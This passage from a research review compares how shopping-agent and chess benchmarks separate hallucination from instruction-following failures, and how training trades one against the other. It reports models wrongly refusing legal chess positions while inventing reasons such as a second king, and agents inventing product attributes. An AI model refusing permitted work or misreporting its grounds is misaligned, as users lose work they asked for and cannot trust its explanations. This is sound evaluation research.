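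### How the two failures come apart

The cart results below come from 100 general shopping trials per agent. The other 60 trials consist of 50 for groceries and 10 that test whether agents refuse lawful requests for politically sensitive goods. The last three columns are error rates, so lower is better.

| Agent | Exact-cart success | Cart precision | Cart recall | Phantom actions | Wrong numbers | Unsupported attributes |
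|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.076 | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.055 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| Gemma4 26B | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.084 | 0.019 | 0.060 |
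| Qwen3 30B | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.252 |

GPT-OSS 20B has the second-highest exact-cart success, but its rate of unsupported attributes is about four times that of most other agents. Its error rate for numbers is ordinary, so the problem is in how it describes products. Qwen3 30B does badly on both measures. By exact-cart success alone, GPT-OSS 20B looks slightly better than Gemma4 31B, but Gemma4 31B invents far fewer product details.

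In one trial, GPT-OSS 20B described some liquorice twists as "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue listed them as chewy. The customer chose a different liquorice and the final cart was exactly right, so the trial counted as a complete success on the cart despite an attribute error rate of 100 per cent. The published rates are averages across trials, so a trial with one attribute claim counts as much as a trial with twenty.

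The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-OSS 20B's exact-cart success runs from 0.44 to 0.64 and overlaps every other agent's interval except Qwen3 30B's, so its exact rank is uncertain. It is safer to conclude that GPT-OSS 20B fills carts about as well as several agents that make far fewer unsupported claims.

Exact-cart success also covers more than instruction following, because an agent can fail by running out of turns, which is a different fault from disregarding a stated colour. Qwen3 30B ran out of turns in 63 per cent of its trials, usually because it had done too little. Gemma4 26B had an exact-cart success of 0.27 on a group of fairly simple tasks but 0.53 on the most complex ones. It used its early turns for friendly conversation and questions about size or gender, and the simpler tasks allowed fewer turns.

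An agent can meet every stated requirement and still fail, because only the target product counts and customers sometimes withhold details such as size or budget. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) deals with hidden requirements more explicitly. In its 662 tasks, some requirements appear in the customer's request, some in a profile that the agent must look up, and some only in answers to clarifying questions. The rubrics record each requirement's source, so an evaluator can distinguish an agent that ignored a stated requirement from one that never discovered a hidden one.

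### How reliable the attribute scores are

The attribute result is the most striking in the study by Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, but it depends on scoring by a judge model, Claude. To test that scoring, they had GPT-5.4 rescore 300 trials from Qwen3 30B and Qwen3.6 27B. The average H was 0.90 with Claude and 0.85 with GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 found about 50% more errors. The correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.60 for hallucination and 0.92 for the correctness of the agents' tool calls, which is scored more by fixed rules.

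A stricter judge would probably raise every agent's error rate and leave a fourfold gap largely intact, but the check does not establish this because it left out GPT-OSS 20B and pooled the results of the other two agents. The researchers also have not compared either judge with human labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate. The claim check was the most expensive of the judged measures, at about $18 for each agent's set of trials.

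The cart scores avoid this uncertainty but depend on how the simulated customer behaves. After a failed search, the customer sometimes gives the exact product name, which makes the next search easy. A real shopper might not know the name, or might leave. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde cite an earlier study in which one agent's success rate shifted by almost nine percentage points when a different model played the customer.

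### Scoring the product without the explanation

A recorded catalogue makes it possible to check an agent's claims, but not every evaluator does so. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ShoppingBench*, use a simulated shop with more than 2.5 million real products from the online retailer Lazada, and score only the products that an agent recommends. Each product gets one point for a title similar enough to the target's, one for a price in the right range, and one for each requested feature it has. If F is the number of requested features, the score is

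r = (title point + price point + matching features) / (2 + F).

With three requested features, a product that misses only one of them scores 4/5. The average of these scores is a per-constraint measure. Wang and colleagues also report the absolute success rate, which requires a perfect score and, where relevant, a total within budget or all products from one shop. When GPT-4.1 had to find a single product, its average score was 83.6 per cent and its absolute success rate was 59.6 per cent. On tasks with vouchers and budgets, the figures were 72.8 and 30.4 per cent.

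Neither score covers what the agent tells the customer. In one case, a customer asked for men's sandals in a colour called "twist", and GPT-4.1 recommended a black pair. The recommendation broke the colour constraint, but the reply correctly described the sandals as black. If the reply had called them "twist", it would also have contained a hallucination, but the score would have been the same.

Fixed rules can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues sorted the causes of 60 failed attempts by GPT-4.1 into five categories. One was "metric issue", which suggests that the scoring was sometimes at fault. The recorded answer may be mistaken too. One task asks for a textbook on the subject that Kunihiko Kodaira began studying at Kyoto Imperial University in 1922. The expected answer is physics, and GPT-4.1 failed because it guessed mathematics. But Kodaira was born in 1915, so the question cannot be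 right. The program could only check whether the agent's answer matched the recorded one.

### Requirements and reasons on the open web

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasons an agent gives as well as the products it recommends, but uses the open web instead of a fixed catalogue. Shopping experts helped write 145 difficult requests and a rubric for each. One score is the average share of requirements that the recommended products meet. The other, Rationale Validity, is the share of the agent's reasons that are factually correct and logically sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges both using Google Search.

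| | Requirements met | Valid reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 68.2% | 91.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 62.4% | 87.7% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 59.3% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.1% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 74.3% |

ChatGPT Deep Research found more suitable products than GPT-5.2 but gave worse reasons for them. Tou and colleagues suggest that combining a lot of evidence may make a report less faithful to it. GPT-4o did worst on both measures, so a model that does worse on one does not always do better on the other.

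GPT-5.2's own scores are harder to explain. Its products failed to meet about 48 per cent of the requirements, but only about 8 per cent of its reasons were invalid. If both scores cover the same products, then in at least 40 per cent of cases the product did not meet a requirement and the judge still accepted the reason. The reports may have said where products fell short, which would help a shopper. The judge may also have accepted reasons too readily. The published scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

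The judge for the reports agreed with people on 94.5 per cent of individual verdicts. As in FACTS Grounding, raw agreement is a weak guide to the judge's accuracy, because most of the reasons were valid. The product scores also depended on the choice of judge. GPT-5's products met 36.6 per cent of the requirements with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge and 48.7 per cent with Gemini, although the ranking of the three models in this check did not change.

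### Separate rules with a combined score

*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed catalogue of 3.28 million products and tests longer conversations in which customers change their minds. Its instructions to the agent address instruction-following failures and hallucination separately. The constraint rules require the agent to respect firm requirements, discard products that no longer fit after the customer changes their mind, and avoid repeating a product the customer has rejected. The grounding rules require it to consult the catalogue before making claims about a product, forbid it to invent prices, attributes, stock levels or delivery times, and require it to admit uncertainty when the catalogue is incomplete.

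Two of their failure cases show the difference between ignoring an instruction and making a claim without evidence. In one, an agent recommends an 85-millimetre product after the customer has corrected the size to 75 millimetres. In the other, an agent makes an unsupported claim about connecting a digital piano to a speaker with a 6.35-millimetre cable.

The judge, GPT-5.5, gives a single Recommendation Accuracy score from 0 to 2, which covers both whether products suit the customer's known requirements and whether the claims about them are accurate and grounded. A low score could therefore reflect either an instruction-following failure or a hallucination. A separate score, Constraint Updating, covers whether the agent adapts when a requirement changes.

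Yang and colleagues also built their own agent and removed parts of it to see what each contributed. Their results give some indirect evidence about hallucination and instruction-following failures.

| Version of the agent | Recommendation Accuracy | Constraint Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.31 | 1.34 |
| Without the record of the customer's requirements | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| Without the catalogue retriever | 1.09 | 1.07 |
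| Without the final checks on replies | 1.26 | 1.24 |

Removing the record of requirements lowered the Constraint Updating score by about a third and hardly changed Recommendation Accuracy. An agent can therefore become much worse at following changed instructions while most of its recommendations still look sound. Removing the catalogue retriever, however, lowered both scores by similar amounts, possibly because an agent without product information cannot tell which products fit a new requirement.

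One of the final checks removes or softens unsupported product claims, and another blocks recommendations based on outdated requirements. Yang and colleagues removed all the checks together, so the result does not show how much each one helps. Testing them one at a time would show whether they affect different failures.

Unlike Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, they compared their judge with people. Three annotators scored 150 conversations, and the judge's marks matched the combined human ratings in 91 per cent of cases for Recommendation Accuracy and 96 per cent for Constraint Updating. But the annotators used the judge's criteria, so their marks for Recommendation Accuracy also combine grounding with suitability.

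### Separate labels for repairing an agent

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors an agent's recent steps while it is still working, labels any failure it detects and supplies advice from earlier recoveries. The software has separate labels for "hallucination" and "objective drift", both within a broader category of reasoning and grounding failures. Hallucination means introducing facts, tool results or task constraints that do not appear in the record, while objective drift means moving away from the user's original request.

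Their examples come from WebShop, an older simulated shop that scores how well the purchased product fits the request. The advice on hallucination includes not inferring a product's size or material from its title alone, and not reporting "no match" after checking one irrelevant page of results. The advice on drift is to reject a product of the right type that doesn't meet the size, colour or price requirement, even if it is cheap or popular.

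Invented constraints remain a borderline case. Ji and colleagues call it a hallucination when the agent accepts only one brand although the user never mentioned a brand, since nothing in the record supports the restriction. Like the invented requirements in *Intent Engine*, the restriction also departs from the request.

Some evidence suggests that detailed labels are useful. The average WebShop reward was 0.43 when the software selected advice by broad category alone, and 0.50 when the advice also had to share a detailed label with the current failure. The system uses seven such labels, including repetition and stopping at the wrong time, so the gain cannot be credited solely to distinguishing hallucination from drift.

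Ji and colleagues report recovery rates only for the broad categories, so it is unclear whether hallucination or drift was easier to repair. According to the software's own checks, the agent recovered from 70 per cent of reasoning and grounding failures. In a review of 200 excerpts, people agreed with 86 per cent of the software's decisions on whether to intervene, but they did not check whether it had assigned the right label.

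### What live prices and stock would change

Prices and stock stay fixed during the tests by Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and by Yang and colleagues, so researchers can repeat a trial and give every agent the same conditions. In a live shop, where prices can change, a single catalogue entry would not be enough to check a price.

Suppose an agent correctly quotes 749 dollars for a laptop, but the price rises to 829, above the customer's 800-dollar budget, before the agent buys it. As with an out-of-date page, the evaluator needs the earlier price to see that the quote was not a hallucination and the later price to see that the purchase broke the budget constraint.

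Even small price changes could distort the results. The eight agents' error rates for numbers range from 0.011 to 0.045. If 3 per cent of prices changed between an agent's statement and the evaluator's check, an agent that quoted every price correctly and made no other numerical claims would appear to have an error rate of about 0.03. That is close to GPT-OSS 20B's measured rate and as large as most of the differences between agents.

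Changes in stock would affect the cart scores. In the fixed shop, an agent that reports finding no match is always wrong, but in a live shop the product may have sold out, which could make the target cart impossible for any agent to complete. Evaluators would have to record stock at each step and decide in advance which substitutes the customer would accept.

A live shop would also change what counts as efficient behaviour. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde count repeating a lookup in the same turn as redundant if the agent has changed nothing in between. If prices can change on their own, however, checking again just before buying is sensible. The fixed shop therefore cannot test whether an agent knows when to check again.

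## Games: illegal moves, false board claims and format errors

A chess program can list the piece on each square and every legal move, so an evaluator can check every move a language model makes. The correct answer can't change before the check, as a price or web page might. The gaming tasks in the AI Consumer Index require only advice about games, but in the studies below the model plays the game or answers questions about a position.

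### Four errors in one position

Suppose a model plays White. White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on b5, f7, g7 and h7. The prompt asks for one legal move, written as the starting square followed by the destination. The best reply is "a1a8", which moves the rook to the back rank and gives checkmate. Four other replies go wrong in different ways:

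| Reply | What is wrong | Hallucination? | Instruction-following failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring the rook to the back rank." | A program cannot read it as a move | No | Yes |
| c1h6 | No piece stands on c1 | Yes | Yes |
| a1b2 | Rooks do not move diagonally | No | Yes |
| a1a4 | The pawn on b5 can take the rook | No | No |

The first reply gives good advice in the wrong format. The last reply loses the rook for nothing, but the move is legal and correctly formatted, so the error is poor play.

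Calling "c1h6" a hallucination takes some interpretation, because a move is not a statement. But the move presupposes a piece on c1, much as an agent that says it will click "Submit" presupposes a "Submit" button. The diagonal rook move only breaks the rules, since it presupposes nothing false about where the pieces are.

An explanation can change how a reply is classified. If the model plays the legal move "a1a4" but falsely claims that no black piece can take the rook, the reply contains a hallucination. If it plays "a1b2" and claims that rooks may move one square diagonally, the reply contains both an illegal move and a hallucination.

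A program can sort bare moves by running four tests in a fixed order. It checks whether it can read a move, whether the player has a piece on the starting square, whether the move is legal, and how much worse the move is than a chess engine's choice. It labels each reply by the first test the reply fails.

### Different names for the same errors

Few studies separate all four errors. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) have models play full games, and a model loses if it uses up its attempts without a valid reply. They call this an instruction-following error, whether the replies were unreadable or named illegal moves, but in a separate error analysis they attribute illegal moves to hallucination. The project's web page, *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, presents a single count of mistakes as a measure of both instruction following and resistance to hallucination.

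*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats an illegal move as a failure to follow the game's constraints. Its prompts for chess, Connect Four and tic-tac-toe include the legal moves, so a model that plays any other move has ignored part of its prompt. The model may retry up to ten times before it loses the game. Models made more illegal moves in chess than in the simpler games.

SPIN-Bench also has 1,280 planning puzzles, in which the model writes a sequence of actions. Yao and colleagues separate plans that break a constraint, plans that obey the constraints but miss the goal, and a remainder that includes unreadable answers. These groups correspond roughly to illegal moves, weak moves and format errors. GPT-4o broke a constraint in 82 per cent of the puzzles and obeyed the constraints but missed the goal in 4 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 29 and 45 per cent.

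In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) counts moves by nonexistent pieces as hallucinations and reports them separately from other illegal moves. Fauber trained small models on records of chess games, then tested them on 1,000 problems that White can solve with one check or checkmate. As the number of training examples grew, moves by nonexistent pieces largely disappeared. Other illegal moves became rarer but persisted after a million examples.

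Fauber's results also depended heavily on the number of attempts. The larger model, with 125 million parameters, proposed a legal move on about 60 per cent of the problems with one try, and on over 99 per cent with up to 100 tries and more random output. Illegal-move rates are therefore comparable only between tests with the same retry rule.

The broadest category comes from Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They ask for the strongest move in each of 1,500 positions and count unreadable answers as illegal moves. Because they also publish the share of unreadable answers, a reader can partly undo the pooling:

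| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All answers counted as illegal | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| Unreadable answers | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| Readable but illegal moves | 16.0% | 19.5% |

The pooled rate makes Claude Opus look much worse than Gemini at following the rules of chess, but almost half of its "illegal moves" were answers that the program could not read. This does not prove that Claude Opus follows the rules better than Gemini, because some of the unreadable answers may have contained illegal moves.

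Pleiss and colleagues also varied how familiar the positions were. A third were common opening positions, a third came from playing 20 random half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), and a program made the rest by placing pieces at random. Gemini's illegal-move rate rose from 0.2 to 8.2 to 51.6 per cent across the three groups, and Claude Opus's rose from 2.2 to 17.0 to 72.0 per cent. The rules are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues read this as a failure to apply them in unfamiliar settings. But the models may also have misread where the pieces were, which would make many of the errors hallucinations. Counting the illegal moves that used pieces that weren't there would help separate the two explanations.

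### Games that end in an invalid reply

Kolasani and colleagues had most of their models play 30 games each as Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. On each turn, the model can ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It has up to ten exchanges to make a move and three attempts per exchange to give a valid reply, and it loses if it runs out of either. A game is drawn after 100 moves by each side. The prompt offers the list of legal moves but includes no explicit requirement that the move be legal. Under a strict definition of an instruction-following failure, an illegal move therefore breaks an implied requirement, while an unreadable reply breaks an explicit one.

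The results differ sharply between ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in a separate block of text before they answer.

| | Ended by instruction errors | Drawn | Won | Lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, average | 24.4% | 30.2% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 71.9% | 24.6% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| o3, medium effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
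| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.0% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Kolasani and colleagues describe their two averages, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, as covering 44 models that scored above zero. But the results for individual models match those averages only if 35 other models, which lost every game to instruction errors, are included. Among the 44, instruction errors ended about 41 per cent of games for non-reasoning models and 9 per cent for reasoning models. The gap is still large, but the typical non-reasoning model that could play at all was considerably more reliable than the reported average of 71.9 per cent suggests.

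GPT-4o never lost a game to an invalid reply, yet it beat a random opponent in only 3 per cent of games. Its problem was weak play. DeepSeek-R1 won seven times as often but lost most of its games to instruction errors. The main score merges the two problems:

score = 50% + (share of games won − share of games lost) / 2.

GPT-4o scores 48 per cent by this formula and DeepSeek-R1 scores 32 per cent. However, DeepSeek-R1 won 58 per cent of the games it completed and lost none. Its main problem was submitting moves reliably, but a developer who saw only the scores might conclude that it was the weaker chess player.

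Another experiment supports this diagnosis. Kolasani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini suggest replies at each step, then had a model from the GPT-4.1 family, which follows instructions well, write the final reply. With this setup, no game ended in an instruction error, and the score rose from 32.3 to 62.9 per cent. The GPT-4.1 models are poor at chess, so the better results probably came from moves that DeepSeek-R1 could already find.

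In a broader set of 76 models, 62 per cent of the mistakes were replies that named no recognizable action, and 38 per cent were illegal moves. Kolasani and colleagues note that a model sometimes chose an illegal move even when the list of legal moves was already in the conversation, and they call this hallucination. The label fits a move by a missing piece, which misrepresents the board, but a forbidden move by a real piece may only disregard the list. A program could separate these cases using the logs, but the published analysis does not.

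### Changing what the model is shown

Kolasani and colleagues tested how much the set-up matters by varying the input to two reasoning models, again over 30 games. Some versions described the board in FEN, a standard one-line notation for a chess position. The table gives the main score.

| What the model sees | Grok 3 Mini, low effort | o4-mini, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request (standard test) | 61.7% | 73.3% |
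| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board in FEN on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN on request, no legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Standard test plus the moves played so far | 75.0% | 76.7% |

Kolasani and colleagues take the gains in the first four rows as a sign that models struggle to choose the right action when they have to request information. That may be so, but neither model lost a game to an instruction error in the standard test, over the 50 or more games that each eventually played. Their higher scores must therefore come from turning draws into wins. Showing these two models the board and the moves seems to have improved their play more than their compliance with instructions.

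Removing the list of legal moves had a different effect. Grok's score fell by 27 points compared with the other FEN version, and a score of 36.7 per cent means that it lost at least eight more games than it won. The random opponent almost never checkmated a reasoning model, so invalid moves probably caused most of the losses. o4-mini fell by only 8 points, which is within the range of chance for 30 games. (The main text of *LLM CHESS* reports a gain for o4-mini, but only because it compares this version with the standard test, which does not use FEN.)

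The project's current leaderboard, *LLM Chess*, measures playing strength separately from compliance. It ranks models by Elo, a rating based on results against opponents of known strength, and also reports how far their games got on average before an invalid reply ended them.

Newer models play chess much better. In the original study, o3 at low effort had an Elo of about 758, a little above the average Chess.com user. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 1963, Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 and GPT-6 Astra at 1864. These ratings use a different scale from the original study, so the gap between them and 758 does not measure the improvement. The order of the three models is also uncertain, because Claude Fable 5.2 had played only 11 games and GPT-6 Astra only 14.

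The ranking also lists what appears to be the share of legal moves: 99.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 99.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 98.2 for Claude Fable 5.2. Even error rates this small add up over a game, as they do over claims and constraints. If errors were independent, a model whose moves are legal 98.2 per cent of the time would have only a 48 per cent chance of making 40 legal moves in a row (0.982^40 ≈ 0.48).

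### Positions that call for a refusal

A model can also fail by answering when it should decline. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings, no black king or a white pawn on the first rank. They instructed the models to check each position and, if it was illegal, to leave the numerical fields empty and describe the problem. They counted any numerical evaluation as a failure.

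| Model | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% |

Kimi's rate would be 80.6 per cent without the 41 requests that failed for technical reasons. Gemini was the only model that reasoned before answering, which may have helped it.

Each numerical answer broke an explicit instruction, but the cause is usually unclear. The model may have missed the second king, or noticed it and scored the position anyway. The model also named a violation in only one of the 764 numerical answers, so that answer is a clear instruction-following failure. The other 763 at least imply that the position is legal.

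A high rejection rate is useful only if the model accepts legal positions. In another part of the study, Hu and colleagues rotated legal positions without pawns 180 degrees, which keeps them legal. The six models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 before rotation. In 818 of these refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. One message from Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the squares of two white kings.

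These refusals contain hallucinations and also fail to deliver the evaluation the user requested. A model that abstains can still make false claims, because it may invent its reason for abstaining. An evaluator who treated every empty score as proper caution would miss the hallucinations in all 818 refusals.

Grok's results show why the test also needs legal positions. Grok rejected 278 of the 500 illegal positions (56 per cent), but it also refused at least one of the two legal positions in 387 of the 500 rotated pairs. It therefore wrongly refused at least 39 per cent of the legal positions in that set, so its rejections of illegal positions are weak evidence that it can recognize them. The rotated positions look unusual, however, and Grok would probably refuse fewer positions from ordinary games.

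### Questions about a known state

Unlike LLM CHESS, HalluWorld scores almost any wrong answer as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues built it from three kinds of world: grids with objects and doors, chess positions, and records of software tasks. In each, a program or a detailed record determines the true state, and the model answers questions about what it has observed.

The chess part has seven types of question, each asked about 50 positions. Some require reading the board, for example deciding whether White can capture a particular pawn. Others require looking one or two moves ahead. In the remaining two, the model gets only a list of past moves and must either count the captured pieces or give a legal move in the final position. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

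| Model | Reading the board | Looking ahead | Counting captures | Giving a legal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 22.7% | 48.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 28.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 47.3% | 43.0% | 85.4% | 26.0% |
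| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 53.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 gets almost everything right. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning follows long games well but does badly on short look-ahead questions.

The word "hallucination" only loosely describes some of these errors. The board-reading questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would be wrong about half the time, and GPT-4o's 51.3 per cent suggests it did little more than guess. In the last column, an illegal move counts as a hallucination, though LLM CHESS would count it as an instruction-following error. Every question scores 0 or 1, with no separate category for an answer in the wrong format.

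In another test, Liu and colleagues added a FEN description of the board with two pieces swapped. This misled the best models slightly, and GPT-5.5's overall error rate with reasoning rose from 0.3 to 4.0 per cent. But GPT-4o's failure rate on giving a legal move fell from 90 to 46 per cent, probably because a slightly wrong board is more useful than none. If so, many of its illegal moves came from losing track of the pieces, and more accurate information about the board would help it more than a reminder of the rules.

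### What a complete record makes measurable

An evaluator who has the full state of a game can prove that something does not exist, which *KITAB* could not do for book titles. A chessboard has 64 squares, so a program can immediately confirm that no bishop stands on c1.

In chess, an evaluator can also measure wrong refusals on the same task as wrong answers, because a program can list every legal move and confirm that a position is impossible. On the open web, by contrast, nobody can be certain that a shopping agent is right when it reports that no laptop meets the request.

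Because the legal moves are known, a player that picks one at random can also serve as a baseline. Pleiss and colleagues compared move quality against this baseline in two ways. When they gave every illegal move the maximum penalty, which mixes rule-breaking with weak play, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than random play except in familiar positions. When they left out illegal moves to isolate weak play, GPT-5 lost only about a quarter as much value per move as the random player in familiar positions, but did no better than random on the scattered pieces.

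As in the simulated shops, claims in free text must be extracted before a program can check them. Most chess studies avoid this step by scoring only the move or a short answer, so they miss false claims in explanations of legal moves.

An evaluator who controls the record can decide what the model sees and ask about something it cannot know. In HalluWorld's software tasks, the correct answer to some questions is that the available record does not settle the matter. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 23 per cent of these wrong, compared with less than 3 per cent in every other category. In the much simpler grid worlds, it got only 0.1 per cent of such questions wrong. On the open web, an evaluator could rarely be sure that "cannot determine" was the right answer, because the missing fact might be on a page nobody had found.

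## Whether the two failures rise and fall together

If models that hallucinate less always followed instructions better, an evaluator could measure one failure and infer the other. Researchers have tested this link by training a model on one skill and measuring both, and by changing the instruction while keeping the model and questions the same. Scores from models evaluated on both kinds of test also provide evidence, but they are harder to interpret.

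### Training on one skill at the expense of the other

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained small open models in two stages. They trained LLaMA-7B first on tasks that supply a text, such as answering questions from retrieved passages and summarizing news articles, and then on about 257,000 general instructions with good answers. After the second stage, GPT-4's rating of the model's replies to open-ended requests rose from 0.30 to 0.74. The faithfulness of its summaries and full-sentence answers, meaning how far the supplied text supported them, fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

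A second experiment reversed the training order. It started with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, and then trained it on the tasks with supplied texts. Faithfulness rose, but the instruction-following score fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

Answer length could also explain these declines, because instruction training made LLaMA's answers longer and grounding training made Vicuna's shorter. Wu and colleagues therefore scored short and long answers separately. LLaMA's faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more among the long answers. Vicuna's instruction score fell by 36.8 per cent in a general sample and by 22.0 per cent among answers whose length had hardly changed. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the declines.

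Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to conflicting aims in the training data. Answers average 305 tokens in their instruction collection but 6 in one of the question-answering sets. They also removed every instruction that came with a supplied text, so the second stage of LLaMA's training never rewarded staying within a document. This makes the experiment cleaner, but ordinary instruction data usually include some tasks with a supplied text and might do less harm.

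Mixing the two kinds of data removed most of the conflict, as the results for Vicuna show:

| Further training | Faithfulness, summaries and full sentences | Faithfulness, extracted phrases | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Grounding tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

In RESET-S, a version of the paper's own method, the mixed model writes several answers to each prompt, automatic judges score them, and the model trains again on 2,000 of the best. Some of its gain in faithfulness may be specific to the measure, since similar scores were used to select the training answers and to grade the result. But the mixed model had recovered almost all of the lost instruction score before this step, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

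Despite its name, the instruction score rates general answer quality and doesn't check constraints one by one. The prompts for the grounding tasks told the model not to include new information beyond the passages, so adding an outside fact made an answer ungrounded and also broke a constraint. By that standard, instruction training made LLaMA worse at obeying that constraint.

The column for extracted phrases has the opposite problem. The prompt asked for an exact phrase from the passages, and any answer that did not appear there word for word scored 0. A correct answer in the model's own words would have scored 0 even though it invented nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Vicuna did not follow their prompt template at first, so much of the rise from 0.10 to 0.92 was probably an improvement in format. The experiment is good evidence that training on one kind of task can damage another,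 but weaker evidence that hallucination rises when instruction-following failures fall, or the reverse, because each score partly measures the other failure.

### A method that raises both scores

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, report gains in both faithfulness and instruction following. They wrote passages that contradict well-known facts, for example by making the English footballer Bobby Moore an American. Each question had a "faithful" answer that agreed with the passage and a "stubborn" one that agreed with reality. They then trained four models to prefer the faithful answer, using direct preference optimization. For a prompt x with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, this method minimizes

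loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the faithful answer becomes more likely relative to the stubborn one.

The table shows percentage scores before and after training. The second column covers questions that depend on one altered fact. In the test in the third column, the prompt includes a change to a fact and five worked examples, and the model has to answer a question that depends on the change. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

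| Model | Follows the passage | Applies a stated change | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 74.5 → 80.2 | 32.9 → 31.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 67.9 → 82.5 | 40.8 → 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 58.4 → 82.3 | 54.7 → 52.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 71.3 → 81.8 | 42.8 → 43.0 |

Bi and colleagues call the third column "instruction following", but it tests much the same skill as the second, since both require the model to rely on the prompt over its memory. Neither involves a word limit, a format or a budget, so the result does not contradict *Dancing in Chains*. The last column is more informative because it shows that a model can become much better grounded without becoming noticeably more or less truthful when it has no text to draw on.

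Stronger models did worse on the altered passages before any such training. GPT-4o followed the passage on 12.1 per cent of the single-fact questions, compared with 61.5 per cent for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4o is much more capable, but what it learned in training is also more likely to be right when a passage contradicts it.

### Instruction tuning and false statements

More recent models show a similar pattern. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared base models, which have had no instruction training, with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Each prompt put a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", before a yes-or-no question. A model accepted the statement only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. If C is the number of times a model sided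 with the prompt and M the number of times it sided with its memory, then

context-following rate = C / (C + M).

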